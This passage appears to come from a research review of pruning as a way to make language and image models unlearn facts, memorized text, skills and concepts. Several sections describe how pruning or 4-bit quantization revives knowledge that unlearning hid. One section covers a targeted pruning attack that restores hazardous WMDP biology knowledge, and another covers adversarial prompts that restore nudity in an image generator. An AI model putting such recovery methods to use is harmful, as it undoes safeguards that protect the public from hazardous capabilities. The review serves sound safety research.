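More recent results complicate the picture. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, compressed six models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, and tested them on ten benchmarks. For pruning they used SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, calibrated on general instructions and answers. Knowledge held up comparatively well. Following several instructions at once, solving maths problems in steps and writing working code suffered more. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, satisfied every instruction in 72% of prompts before pruning and 64% afterwards. (In the stricter 2:4 pattern, also at 50% sparsity, it managed 45%.)

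Differences between the tests may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that facts go first. The pattern test needs a single label, while a maths solution needs many correct steps in a row, so small errors accumulate. Ning and colleagues also tested knowledge largely through multiple choice, while the closed-book questions required the exact answer. Within one set of models, Jaiswal and colleagues likewise found that accuracy fell more gradually on MMLU than on factual questions, which they attributed to the model choosing an answer on MMLU instead of producing one.

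The evidence therefore supports only the claim that, as pruning increases, unaided recall declines before the ability to use information in the prompt. It does not show that pruning harms facts more than skills in general. Two unlearning papers could reach opposite verdicts on the same pruned model because they used different tests. A paper that measured forgetting by free recall and retained utility by reading comprehension would find some selectivity. If it instead used multiple choice for the forget set and maths for utility, pruning would seem to harm utility more than knowledge of the forget set.

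### Other facts fall too

Even if undirected pruning damages stored facts most, it uses no information about which facts are in the forget set, and the forget set is only a small part of what a model knows.

For a forget set chosen at random from a larger pool of facts, we can say exactly what to expect. Let $\Delta_F(s)$ be the fall in accuracy on the forget set at sparsity $s$, and $\Delta_R(s)$ the fall on the rest of the pool. The mask does not depend on which facts we chose, so

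$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_F(s)] = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_R(s)]$$

at every sparsity, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible choices of forget set. More pruning makes both falls larger without separating them. TOFU comes close to this case, since its invented authors have the same kind of biography and the model learns about all of them in the same way. If an experiment found that undirected pruning removed 10% of the authors and spared the rest, we should suspect a mistake or luck.

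Some kinds of knowledge are more fragile than others, and real forget sets are not random samples. Ning and colleagues compared C-Eval, a broad exam across academic disciplines, with RoleEval, a set of questions about particular characters that they use to test rare knowledge. Most models kept more of their C-Eval score than of their RoleEval score, and the gap was wider under pruning than under quantization (storing weights with fewer bits). Accuracy on a forget set of obscure facts might therefore fall faster than accuracy on an average set of facts. Accuracy on other obscure facts would fall too, and the usual utility tests could miss this because they mostly cover better-known things.

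*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), a study of models' internals, suggests the opposite. It applied magnitude pruning and Wanda to three models with one or two billion weights, removing up to 60% of the weights. It then used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state into many "features", some of which respond to a recognizable topic or pattern. Pruning mainly destroyed generic features that were active on a lot of text, while specialized ones survived better. If rare facts depend on specialized features, they should be relatively safe.

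The two results are hard to reconcile, but the behavioural one deserves more weight in judging unlearning because it measures answers directly. In the feature study, surviving features affected the model's output no more than destroyed ones did. Autoencoders trained from different random seeds agreed on only about 2–4% of their features by the paper's matching criterion, although the pattern of damage was consistent.

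Jaiswal and colleagues also found that pruning lowered MMLU scores more in the humanities and social sciences than in science and mathematics. General pruning meant to remove hazardous biology and chemistry might therefore remove more history and law than science. This is a guess, because none of these experiments tested it on WMDP.

The choice of pruning rule can strongly affect how much knowledge a model appears to lose. At about 46% sparsity, Vicuna-13B scored 31.7% on MMLU after magnitude pruning, 45.3% after Wanda and 46.3% after SparseGPT. Chance is 25%, and the unpruned 7-billion-weight Vicuna, which has about as many weights as the pruned models had left, scored 46.7%. If the magnitude-pruned model also scored near chance on WMDP, reporting only forget accuracy would make magnitude pruning look like an excellent unlearning method, while the Wanda-pruned model might appear to have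 forgotten little. Since neither rule targets the forget set and the sparsity is the same, the difference would mostly reflect how badly each rule had damaged the model.

### Text that a model has learned by heart

Some forget sets consist of passages the model can recite, such as copyrighted prose or private records. In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) tested whether magnitude pruning reduces recitation in Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from the Pile and counted the passage as memorized if the model continued it word for word. Each estimate of memorization came from 5,000 passages.

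The researchers ranked all the weights in the 6.9-billion-weight model together and deleted 30% or 40% of them. Averaged over the two pruning levels, the share of memorized passages halved from 1.8% to 0.9%, while perplexity rose from 8.23 to 9.02. In the 12-billion-weight model, the share fell from 2.2% to 1.4%.

That looks like a better trade than the one for facts, but recitation is easily disrupted because a passage counts only if every token is right. Suppose pruning leaves each token of a 50-token passage with a 98% chance of staying correct, independently of the others. The model then recites the whole passage with probability $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$, even though it still gets 49 tokens in 50 right on average. Modest general damage could therefore halve the measured memorization while leaving the content largely available in paraphrase. That might satisfy a publisher worried about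 copying, but it should not satisfy a person whose address is in the passage.

The numbers also need some caution. The unpruned 410-million-weight model has about 1.5% memorized passages in the results for lighter pruning, but about 0.5% in those for heavier pruning. These baselines should agree because they come from the same unpruned model, and the gap of 75 passages against 25 is too large for chance alone to explain easily. The baselines for the 6.9-billion-weight model vary less, so its result is more believable.

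Gupta and colleagues also varied where they pruned. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, pruning only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, reduced memorization the most, to 0.6%, but raised perplexity to 10.96. Pruning only the last quarter of the layers reduced memorization to 0.7% with a perplexity of 9.00, both lower than when they pruned the whole model. However, the hidden-state experiment by Kim and colleagues is a reason to distrust late-layer pruning in particular, because the earlier layers may still compute the answer.

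Jin and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers mattered more for facts. In LLaMA-13B, deleting 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced accuracy on closed-book questions by 14% more than deleting 60% of the attention weights. So the best place to prune may differ between a forget set of passages and a forget set of facts. This comparison is weak because the two experiments used different models and pruning rules.

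Random pruning is a useful check on all such results. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. It compared removing heads that seemed redundant on a benchmark with removing heads at random. In one setting, GPT-2-XL still reproduced 473 memorized sequences after the guided pruning and only 330 after the random pruning. Random pruning therefore reduced memorization more, but it also raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.08 to 146.82.

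The guided version preserved performance on the benchmark, but the heads were selected using that same benchmark, so this is an easy test of retained utility. The random control still shows why a low memorization count means little on its own. For magnitude or Wanda pruning, the equivalent control would be to delete random weights until the model's utility matches that of the pruned model, then compare how much memorized text each one recites.

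### Pruning a model that has already unlearned

All of these experiments pruned models that still had their knowledge. If gradient-based unlearning has already suppressed a model's knowledge of the forget set, light pruning can bring it back.

The most direct evidence comes from two self-published 2026 experiments, each its author's first project. Both used TOFU with the 10% forget set and measured the average probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, which is related to forget accuracy but not the same. One write-up mistakenly says TOFU has 450 authors when it has 200, and the other counts 200 questions in a forget set of 400. The results below deserve about as much trust as a careful pilot study.

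The larger experiment used Llama-3.1-8B. After training on all the authors, the model gave the correct forget-set answers a probability of 0.992. A reference model that had never trained on the forget-set authors gave them 0.104. The researcher then applied three unlearning methods separately: GradDiff, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) and RMU, which trains the model to push its hidden states for the forget set towards a random direction. Finally, the researcher deleted the smallest weights across all the linear layers, with no further training.

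| Sparsity | GradDiff | SimNPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unlearned only) | 0.028 | 0.088 | 0.067 |
| 10% | 0.187 | 0.112 | 0.124 |
| 20% | 0.979 | 0.333 | 0.963 |
| 30% | 0.938 | 0.935 | 0.940 |

At 20% sparsity, the GradDiff model was almost as confident in the answers it had been trained to forget as the model that had never unlearned them. Its general utility score, which combines results on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, also rose from 0.465 to 0.637, close to the reference model's 0.648. A developer who pruned this model to save memory would see it improve on the usual tests and have no reason to suspect that knowledge of the forget set had returned.

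These numbers support the same conclusion however the reversal happens. The authors are invented and magnitude pruning uses no text, so pruning cannot have added information about them to the model. A rise from 0.028 to 0.104 might only mean that GradDiff had pushed the answers below their natural level. A value far above 0.104 requires information about those authors, which could only have come from the surviving weights, so in this experiment the gradient-based methods had hidden the knowledge.

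In the table, all three models at 30% sparsity still gave the correct answers a probability of about 0.94, some 5% below the fully trained model. Undirected pruning of nearly a third of the weights in the linear layers had therefore left most of this knowledge in place. Pruning the fully trained model would have measured this directly, but neither write-up reports that control. Facts that a model has just learned to near certainty may also survive pruning better than facts that appeared a few times in its pretraining data.

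### The smaller experiment

The second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and found much less. It reports recovery as the share of the gap that compression closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{p_{\text{compressed}} - p_{\text{unlearned}}}{p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{full}}$ is the probability before unlearning, 0.881. After NPO it was 0.209. The best result was a recovery of 42% at 20% sparsity, which implies a probability of about

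$$0.209 + 0.42 \times (0.881 - 0.209) \approx 0.491.$$

The same formula gives 99% for GradDiff, 97% for RMU and 27% for SimNPO at 20% sparsity in the larger experiment.

The NPO model already showed some knowledge of the forget set before any pruning. It scored 0.209 and the never-trained reference scored 0.116, although the write-up says that every unlearned model was at or below that reference. The author also read the model's answers to 20 forget-set questions, and even after 20% pruning it did not produce the forgotten names, book titles or awards. The probability measure is calculated by giving the model the earlier words of the correct answer at each step, so it can rise because the model has become better at predicting the rest of the sentence rather than the forgotten fact. This matters a great deal for a score of 0.491 but hardly at all for 0.979, which requires nearly every token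 to be likely.

In the smaller model, SimNPO and a version of PO recovered by no more than 3% at any sparsity that left the model working. The author tested those two methods at 10% and 30% but not at 20%, where NPO peaked, and so could have missed a narrow peak. A missed peak wouldn't explain the whole disagreement, since SimNPO recovered by 94% at 30% sparsity in the larger experiment. The smaller model may have had less spare capacity, or its unlearning may have changed the weights more. With one model per experiment and no repeated runs, we can't tell. Together, the two experiments show that light pruning can undo gradient-based unlearning, but not how often it does.

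### Does the unlearning sit in the smallest weights?

One explanation, proposed alongside the larger experiment, is that unlearning leaves most of the stored knowledge intact and adds a small correction that steers the model away from the answer. If that correction sits mainly in small weights, magnitude pruning deletes it first and leaves the knowledge behind.

To test this, the author subtracted the weights before unlearning from those after it, then counted how many of the weights that had changed most were among the smallest 10%. If the changes were unrelated to weight size, that share would be 10%. The table gives the results for the second matrix of the feed-forward blocks, along with the recoveries calculated from the earlier figures.

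| | GradDiff | SimNPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of change | 0.000025 | 0.000054 | 0.000017 |
| Most-changed weights that are among the smallest 10% | 76% | 52% | 23% |
| Recovery at 10% sparsity | 16% | 3% | 6% |
| Recovery at 20% sparsity | 99% | 27% | 97% |

The overlap predicts the recoveries poorly. Deleting the smallest 10% of the weights should remove about three quarters of GradDiff's largest changes in these matrices, yet it restored only 16% of the lost probability. Most of the recovery came from deleting the next 10%. RMU had the least overlap and still recovered almost completely at 20%, while SimNPO had more than twice as much overlap and recovered only 27%. A threshold effect could explain some of this, if the correction keeps working until enough of it is removed, but the measurements don't test for one.

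The logic also has a gap, because deleting a weight sets it to zero, not to its old value. A weight after unlearning is $W_0 + \delta$, where $W_0$ is its original value and $\delta$ is the change. It is $|\delta|$ away from its original value before pruning and $|W_0|$ away afterwards, so pruning brings it closer only if $|W_0| < |\delta|$. The changes averaged a few hundred-thousandths, but the write-up does not give the size of the deleted weights.

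A modified version of the explanation could still hold despite this objection. Unlearning adjusted the weights jointly, so the changes all push the output the same way, whereas the original values of thousands of tiny weights may largely cancel out. Zeroing those weights would then remove the strong combined effect of the changes and little else. Two further runs would help test this. One would reset the smallest weights to their values before unlearning instead of zeroing them, and the other would delete 20% of the weights at random. If random deletion also restored the answers, the correction's general fragility would matter more than which weights hold it.

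### Rounding the weights instead of deleting them

The larger experiment began as an attempt to replicate a better-known result about quantization. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that rounding an unlearned model's weights to 4 bits restored a substantial part of the forgotten material. They used Llama-2-7B and MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and the Harry Potter books.

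Four-bit quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of only 16 widely spaced levels. If the spacing is $h$ and unlearning has moved a weight by $\delta$, much less than $h$, the weight usually rounds to the same level as it would have before unlearning. For a weight at a random position between levels, the chance that the change survives is about $|\delta|/h$. Most of the changes from unlearning therefore disappear, and the result is close to a rounded copy of the original model. Eight bits allow 256 levels, so the spacing is about 16 times finer and far more of the changes survive.

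The TOFU results fit this account reasonably well. In the larger experiment, 8-bit rounding changed almost nothing. Four-bit rounding raised the probability of the correct answers to 0.672 after GradDiff, 0.649 after RMU and 0.210 after SimNPO. SimNPO, which had made the largest changes, about twice the size of GradDiff's, lost the least of its unlearning. In the smaller experiment, 4-bit rounding raised the NPO model from 0.209 to 0.353, a recovery of about 21%, without harming its utility.

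Pruning at 20% restored more knowledge than 4-bit rounding did in every case where both experiments allow the comparison. This is a little surprising, because rounding puts most weights back near their original values, while pruning sets a fifth of them to zero. It suggests that the explanation for quantization does not carry over directly to pruning, since the size of the change unlearning made to a weight matters directly for rounding, but a pruned weight goes to zero regardless of that size.

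### Deleting the correction on purpose

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that a fairly small correction can hide knowledge a model still holds, although they used the forget set to choose which weights to prune. They unlearned hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B with a method closely related to RMU. Accuracy on the biology part of WMDP fell from 63.9% to 26.8%, close to chance. They then attacked the model, using the set-difference rule of Wei and colleagues to find weights that mattered to the forget set but not to ordinary Wikipedia text. Deleting those weights raised biology accuracy to 57.2%, recovering 82% of the loss. MMLU rose slightly, from 55.9% to 56.5%.

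The experiment covered 25 combinations of list lengths, with no list longer than 7.5% of the weights, and the reported result comes from the combination that restored the most. It therefore shows what a determined attacker with some of the forget set can do, but gives little evidence about what happens when a developer prunes for speed.

In an ordinary model, the same kind of pruning rule is supposed to delete the forget-set knowledge. In an unlearned model, the weights that matter most to the forget set may be the ones that unlearning changed to disrupt that knowledge. The unlearning in this case had altered only three of the model's matrices, so the knowledge could easily have remained elsewhere. When Dang and colleagues instead used cybersecurity text to choose which weights to prune, biology accuracy still rose to 57.9%. The pruned weights were probably part of a disruption that affected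 both subjects, since cybersecurity text provides little information about where a model stores virology knowledge.

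## How well does pruning aimed at the forget set work?

Targeted pruning can lower performance on a forget set much faster than it lowers performance elsewhere. It has worked most clearly on whole skills, image classes and artistic styles. There are far fewer results for individual facts, and those results are weaker.

In an early study from 2024, Pochinkov and Schoots deleted neurons from language models to make them worse at predicting computer code while keeping their ability to predict ordinary text. They offered the results as a low-compute baseline for later work.

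### Scoring neurons

A neuron produces a number, its activation, for each token. Most activations are close to zero, so Pochinkov and Schoots treated zero as the default and measured a neuron's importance by how far its activations depart from it. If $z(d)$ is the activation on token $d$ of a dataset $D$, and $\bar z$ is the average activation, their four measures are

$$I_{\text{freq}} = \frac{\#\{d : z(d) > 0\}}{\#D}, \qquad I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{\#D}\sum_d |z(d)|,$$

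$$I_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\#D}\sum_d z(d)^2}, \qquad I_{\text{std}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\#D}\sum_d \big(z(d) - \bar z\big)^2}.$$

The measures can disagree sharply, for example when one neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest, while another has 0.1 on every token.

| Measure | Rare but strong | Constant but weak |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.01 | 1 |
| Mean absolute activation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
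| Root mean square | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | about 1.0 | 0 |

The standard deviation comes from an argument about information: a neuron with the same activation on every token carries no information about the text.

Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the neurons with the highest ratio of forget-set to retain-set importance. For their main results, they measured importance by mean absolute activation because it worked most reliably.

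They deleted all the feed-forward neurons in 50 steps of 2% each. Before each step, they measured the activations again on the partly pruned model, using a sample of 100,000 next-token predictions. They did this because when one part of a network stops working, another part sometimes takes over its function. In a check on OPT-1.3B, scoring the neurons only once did slightly better at first, but as pruning continued, deleting more neurons sometimes made the model better at code again.

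For comparison, they also deleted neurons at random.

### What it cost to remove coding

The retain set was the Pile with most of its code filtered out. In OPT-6.7B, the largest of the Meta OPT models tested, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%. Code accuracy therefore fell about seven times as fast as general accuracy up to the first point and about three times as fast between the two, as one would expect if pruning removes the most specialized neurons first. By the time perplexity on general text had doubled, perplexity on code had risen 64-fold.

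Undirected pruning can't reliably produce a gap anywhere near that large. But an 80% fall in accuracy may be much more than forgetting code would cause. The smaller OPT-1.3B predicted 70% of code tokens correctly before pruning. From a similar starting point, an 80% fall leaves about 14%, and a model that had never seen code would probably do better than that, because code contains English comments, repeated names and brackets that need closing. A 35% fall leaves about 46%, which might be closer to the right target. Pochinkov and Schoots had no model trained without code, so we can't say what the right target is.

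It is also unclear what the model lost. The most common tokens in Python files include spaces, line breaks and brackets, so a model could lose much of its accuracy by getting worse at predicting layout. Pochinkov and Schoots repeated the measurement without the 50 most common tokens and found slightly more selectivity, so layout probably does not explain the whole effect. However, they did not ask the pruned models to write a program or explain an algorithm, and they note that pruning may have removed the ability to handle text formatted as code but left knowledge of programming principles in place.

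Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder than removing code while keeping general text.

### Feed-forward neurons, attention neurons and dropout

To compare settings, Pochinkov and Schoots used the largest gap between the two drops in accuracy across the 50 steps. For example, a drop of 80% on code and 20% on general text gives a gap of 60 points.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons | Trained with dropout? |
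|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 | yes |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 | yes |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 | yes |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 | no |

The paper describes feed-forward pruning as marginally better in Pythia, but it is marginally worse on these figures. On another accuracy measure, feed-forward neurons led 38.7 to 37.4 after 20 steps. The two methods seem tied. Deleting whole attention heads was much less selective on that measure, with gaps of 15 to 19 points in the three models tested.

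Taking the largest of 50 gaps slightly inflates every method's result, including that of random deletion. When Pochinkov and Schoots reversed the task, forgetting general text and keeping code, some of the attention scores did worse than random deletion. A positive gap alone is therefore weak evidence that a score identifies the right neurons.

They suggest that dropout explains the difference between Pythia and the other models. Dropout sets a random share of activations (a tenth in these models) to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one neuron. They had expected this to spread each ability over more neurons and make it harder to remove. The results suggested the opposite, and they now think dropout makes neurons more specialized. It may do this by discouraging superposition, in which a single neuron helps represent several unrelated things.

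If the hypothesis is right, adding dropout to attention neurons during training would make those neurons more separable too, and a model trained with dropout would be easier to prune selectively than an otherwise identical model trained without it. The paper has no controlled comparison to support either prediction. The four models differ in architecture and training data as well as dropout, and Pythia was trained on the Pile, which was also the source of the retain set.

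In the table's attention column, Pythia's neurons separated better than those of any other model. If dropout in the feed-forward layers merely shifts specialization out of the attention layers, applying dropout to both types of layer might help less than the hypothesis implies.

A developer would have to choose dropout before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. More direct attempts to make knowledge separable have the same limitation. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts, which are sub-networks in a model that sends each token through only a few of them. Pruning would then no longer depend on the knowledge happening to sit in its own neurons.

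### Image classes and toxic comments

The study's most impressive trade-off comes from image classification. Pochinkov and Schoots tried to make a classifier forget one class at a time from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

| Class to forget | Measure | Before | After pruning | Retrained without the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | forget accuracy | 93.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | accuracy on other classes | 89.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
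| | membership attack | 98.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Mushroom | forget accuracy | 94.7 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| | accuracy on other classes | 89.8 | 89.5 | 90.0 |
| | membership attack | 92.8 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

The membership attack tests whether a forgotten picture was in the training data, so a lower score is better. Fine-tuning the classifier on the other 99 classes for five epochs (passes through the data) left its accuracy on rockets at 60.1% and lowered its accuracy on the rest to 85.5%.

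Unlike the coding experiment, this one has a retrained reference, and the pruned model matches it closely. However, 0% forget accuracy is easy to reach. A classifier has a separate output for each class, so switching off the rocket output would also give 0% while the network still detected fins and nose cones. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned inside the network, which is less trivial, but forget accuracy can't distinguish that from switching off the output. Membership attacks usually can't either, because they also work from the classifier's outputs.

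They also pruned neurons that were more active on toxic comments than on civil ones. In GPT2-Large, the share of toxic text among 1,000 samples fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama-2-7B, the toxic share fell from 1.5% to zero and the MMLU score from 33.6% to 33.0%. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the original score had little room to fall even if pruning did damage the model.

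That Llama result came from a single step that deleted 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons. A second step of the same size could reduce MMLU accuracy to 0% and raise perplexity above 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots attribute this collapse to the loss of a few critical feed-forward neurons, because pruning only attention neurons did not cause it. After the collapse, no generated text crossed the toxicity threshold because the model was producing nonsense.

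### Deleting single weights from an image generator

The best evidence for a Wanda-style rule comes from the experiments of Chavhan and colleagues on Stable Diffusion.

For five painters, including Van Gogh and Picasso, pruning made the generated pictures match prompts naming the artist's works less closely. The match score fell from 42.1 to 26.9, a larger drop than any of the four rival methods achieved. General image quality got somewhat worse, with a standard error measure for ordinary pictures rising from 14.5 to 16.9, while two of the rival methods kept it below 16.

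On 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate pictures, the unpruned model generated nudity for 796 and the pruned model for 47. But these prompts are an easy test, because they weren't worded to get around the pruning. When an attacker searched for wording that would, nudity came back in 64.8% of attempts. The same attack restored a picture recognizable primarily as a Van Gogh in only 2% of attempts.

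Chavhan and colleagues also removed ten kinds of object separately. A classifier recognized the removed object in 1.8% of the new pictures on average, and the remaining objects in about 80%. For UCE, which edits weights by formula without pruning, the figures were 2.7% and 80.2%, so pruning had only a small advantage.

Removing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, also removed a few related dog breeds, an important failure that the average does not reflect. The other objects in the test include a church, a parachute and a garbage truck, which have little in common with a spaniel, so accuracy on them could stay high even if the model lost half its dog breeds.

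Combining the separate lists of weights can also delete several concepts together. When several objects were deleted this way, a classifier still recognized 7% of them, compared with 4% for UCE. Chavhan and colleagues warn that deleting very many concepts would degrade images in general, since each concept requires deleting more weights.

They describe the removal as permanent. The deleted values are permanently lost, but in *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) later revived concepts in pruned image generators without retraining.

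### Facts about invented people

Facts are a harder test, and the fullest results come from models that take both pictures and text. In *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025) made two such models forget some of the invented people whose profiles they had learned in fine-tuning. After unlearning, these models may stop answering a question that comes with the person's photograph but still answer it in plain text.

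Their method, MANU, ranks neurons by four measures with nearly the same names as those of Pochinkov and Schoots, but the formulas differ. MANU's absolute importance is

$$I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{|\bar Z_{\text{multi}} - \bar Z_{\text{text}}|}{\bar Z_{\text{multi}} + \bar Z_{\text{text}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar Z_{\text{multi}}$ is the neuron's average absolute activation on questions with pictures and $\bar Z_{\text{text}}$ its average on text alone. It measures how strongly the neuron favours one kind of input.

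This is an odd way to find knowledge of a person, because a neuron that responds equally to someone's face and name scores zero on every measure except variance. MANU adds the four measures together, divides the total for the forget set by the total for the retain set, and deletes the top few percent of neurons. Variance may largely determine which neurons are deleted, because it has no upper limit while the other three measures cannot exceed 1.

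Whatever the reason, it was selective at light pruning. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy when the forget set contained 10% of the profiles.

| Neurons deleted | LLaVA-1.5-7B: forget | LLaVA-1.5-7B: retain | Idefics2-8B: forget | Idefics2-8B: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 46.7 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| 2% | 38.4 | 44.9 | 36.5 | 44.0 |
| 5% | 37.8 | 41.6 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| 10% | 34.8 | 34.2 | 30.2 | 35.8 |

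Pruning the first 2% of neurons gave nearly all the benefit. In LLaVA, going from 2% to 10% lowered accuracy on the forget set by another 3.6 points and accuracy on the other invented people by 10.7. At 10%, accuracy was slightly lower on the people the model was supposed to remember than on those it was supposed to forget. A reader who saw only the 10% results would conclude that neuron pruning isn't selective at all.

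The 2% setting also looks better on multiple choice than on some other tests. When LLaVA had to fill in missing details exactly, its accuracy fell by 7.5 points on the forget set and 3.9 on the retain set, a ratio of about two to one, compared with six to one on multiple choice. Idefics2 was more selective on the fill-in test, losing 15.9 points on the forget set and 1.8 on the retain set, so fill-in questions don't always produce a weaker ratio.

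At 2%, MANU compared well with gradient-based methods on LLaVA. GradDiff's accuracy was 41.6% on the forget set and 43.7% on the retain set, while NPO's was 47.4% and 44.8%. MANU also lowered forget-set accuracy from 47.4% to 37.2% on paraphrased questions with altered pictures. With a larger, 15% forget set, gradient ascent reduced forget-set accuracy slightly more than MANU did, but it lost over six points more on the retain set.

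The main results include no score for a model retrained without the forgotten profiles, so we can't tell whether 38% is roughly what such a model would score by guessing or whether a good deal of knowledge is left. The comparison also lacks a random-pruning control. Liu and colleagues call their work preliminary and leave TOFU, WMDP and resistance to attack for later.

They also credit Pochinkov and Schoots with showing that neuron pruning beats weight pruning. That study compared pruning different kinds of neurons and whole attention heads, but it did not compare its method with pruning individual weights. Whether neuron or weight pruning is better for unlearning remains an open question.

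### Why a fact is harder to isolate than a skill

Pruning neurons to remove a fact makes sense only if the fact depends mostly on a small set of neurons. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) identifies this as the central assumption of neuron-level methods. Pruning to remove a broad skill requires only that some neurons, possibly many thousands, be more active on text that involves the skill than on other text.

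Code differs from prose at almost every token, while questions about two invented authors may differ only in a name and an answer. An importance measure that averages over tokens will therefore pick up the difference between code and prose much more easily. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.5 on ordinary text and 10 on the material to be forgotten. If it reacts to 30% of the tokens in a code file, its average there is

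$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 3.35,$$

which is 6.7 times its average on ordinary text. If it reacts only to the single token in 50 that gives an author's birthplace, the average is

$$0.02 \times 10 + 0.98 \times 0.5 = 0.69,$$

and the ratio is just 1.4. Plenty of neurons that have nothing to do with the birthplace could have a ratio of 1.4 by accident. With the root mean square, the two ratios become about 11 and 3, because squaring gives more weight to rare, strong activations. So the best measure for a skill may not be the best one for a fact, and measuring activations only on the tokens of the answer might help more than either.

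Even if pruning finds a neuron that a fact depends on, deleting it may weaken other facts too. A model stores far more facts than it has neurons, so many neurons presumably serve several facts. By contrast, a skill that uses thousands of neurons has some that are used for little else, and pruning can start with those.

One 2% step removes over ten thousand of OPT-6.7B's roughly half a million feed-forward neurons. That may be reasonable for removing all coding ability, but it is a very imprecise way to remove one person's birthplace.

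The results so far fit this account fairly well. Code separated from general text better than Python did from other code, and removing one dog breed also removed others. But the rocket class was also narrow, one of a hundred, and it separated almost perfectly. This is probably because the classifier was trained to tell rockets from every other class, whereas nothing in next-token prediction pushes a language model to store one author separately from another. The size of the target probably matters less than how much it resembles the retained material and whether training forced the model to keep the two apart.

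Targeting can still help with pruning, even though Ren and colleagues report that changing random regions can unlearn as well as changing supposedly relevant ones. A method that retrains a region can adapt whatever weights it is given, but pruning only sets weights to zero, so it cannot compensate for a bad choice.

### The missing experiments

Direct evidence is thinnest for language models on the standard tests, which account for much of the interest in pruning as an unlearning baseline. Four searches of arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no study that deleted the weights with the highest Wanda scores on the forget set from an ordinary language model and reported the result on WMDP, TOFU or MUSE. The searches did not cover the wider web and could have missed studies that use other terms. They also don't show whether other forms of pruning have results on those tests.

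Dang and colleagues pruned a model that had already undergone unlearning, and Jia and colleagues used Wanda only to choose which weights NPO would train, so neither of these related experiments tests how well pruning aimed at the forget set works on its own.

A simple and useful version of the missing experiment would take a model fine-tuned on TOFU and prune it with ordinary Wanda, with forget-set Wanda and at random. It would set the amount of pruning so that each method reduces retained utility equally. It would then compare each pruned model's forget accuracy with that of a model never trained on the forgotten authors. If forget-set Wanda lowered forget accuracy no further than random pruning did, its score would not have identified the weights that store the facts, however low the accuracy was.

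Even a good result would not show whether pruning had removed the knowledge. Pochinkov and Schoots thought methods like theirs were more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it, unlike training a model to behave differently. They named a suitable test, which is to count the retraining steps a pruned model needs to regain its original performance on the forget set, but did not run it because retraining language models is expensive. The 80% fall in code accuracy they reported could mean that the model lost what it knew about code, or only that it lost a few thousand neurons that a short period of training could replace.

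## What happens when pruning is combined with gradient-based unlearning?

Many unlearning papers that mention pruning also use training. Some prune a model and then train it to forget, while others use a pruning score only to choose which weights to train. In both cases, some or all of the forgetting comes from training, so we can't attribute the result to deleting weights without knowing what each step contributed.

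### Pruning first in image classifiers

In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) pruned image classifiers before applying existing unlearning methods. They argue that approximate unlearning comes closer to retraining when the model has fewer weights.

The argument concerns the removal of a single training example by gradient ascent. It bounds the distance $e(m)$ between the resulting weights and those of a model retrained without the example:

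$$e(m) = \mathcal{O}\big(\eta^2\, t\, \lVert m \odot (\theta_t - \theta_0)\rVert_2\; \sigma(m)\big).$$

The mask $m$ has a 1 for each surviving weight and a 0 for each deleted one. The step size is $\eta$, the number of training steps is $t$, and $\theta_t - \theta_0$ is how far the weights moved during training. The last factor, $\sigma(m)$, measures how sharply the training loss curves along the surviving weights.

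Deleting a weight removes its movement from the norm. If every weight had moved equally far, deleting 95% of them would shrink the norm to $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$ of its original value. Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights, which have probably moved furthest, so the actual reduction should be smaller.

The bound would also be zero if we deleted every weight, since two models made entirely of zeros are identical. Sparse models can therefore be closer together just because they have fewer weights that can differ, so the experiments are better evidence than the bound.

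In the main experiment, Jia and colleagues used ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes. They deleted the smallest 95% of the weights and then made the model forget one class. The table gives averages, with their "unlearning accuracy" converted to forget accuracy.

| Unlearning method | Forget accuracy, unpruned | Forget accuracy, 95% sparse | Test accuracy on other classes, unpruned | Test accuracy on other classes, 95% sparse |
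|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.8 | 91.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 77.5 | 26.4 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
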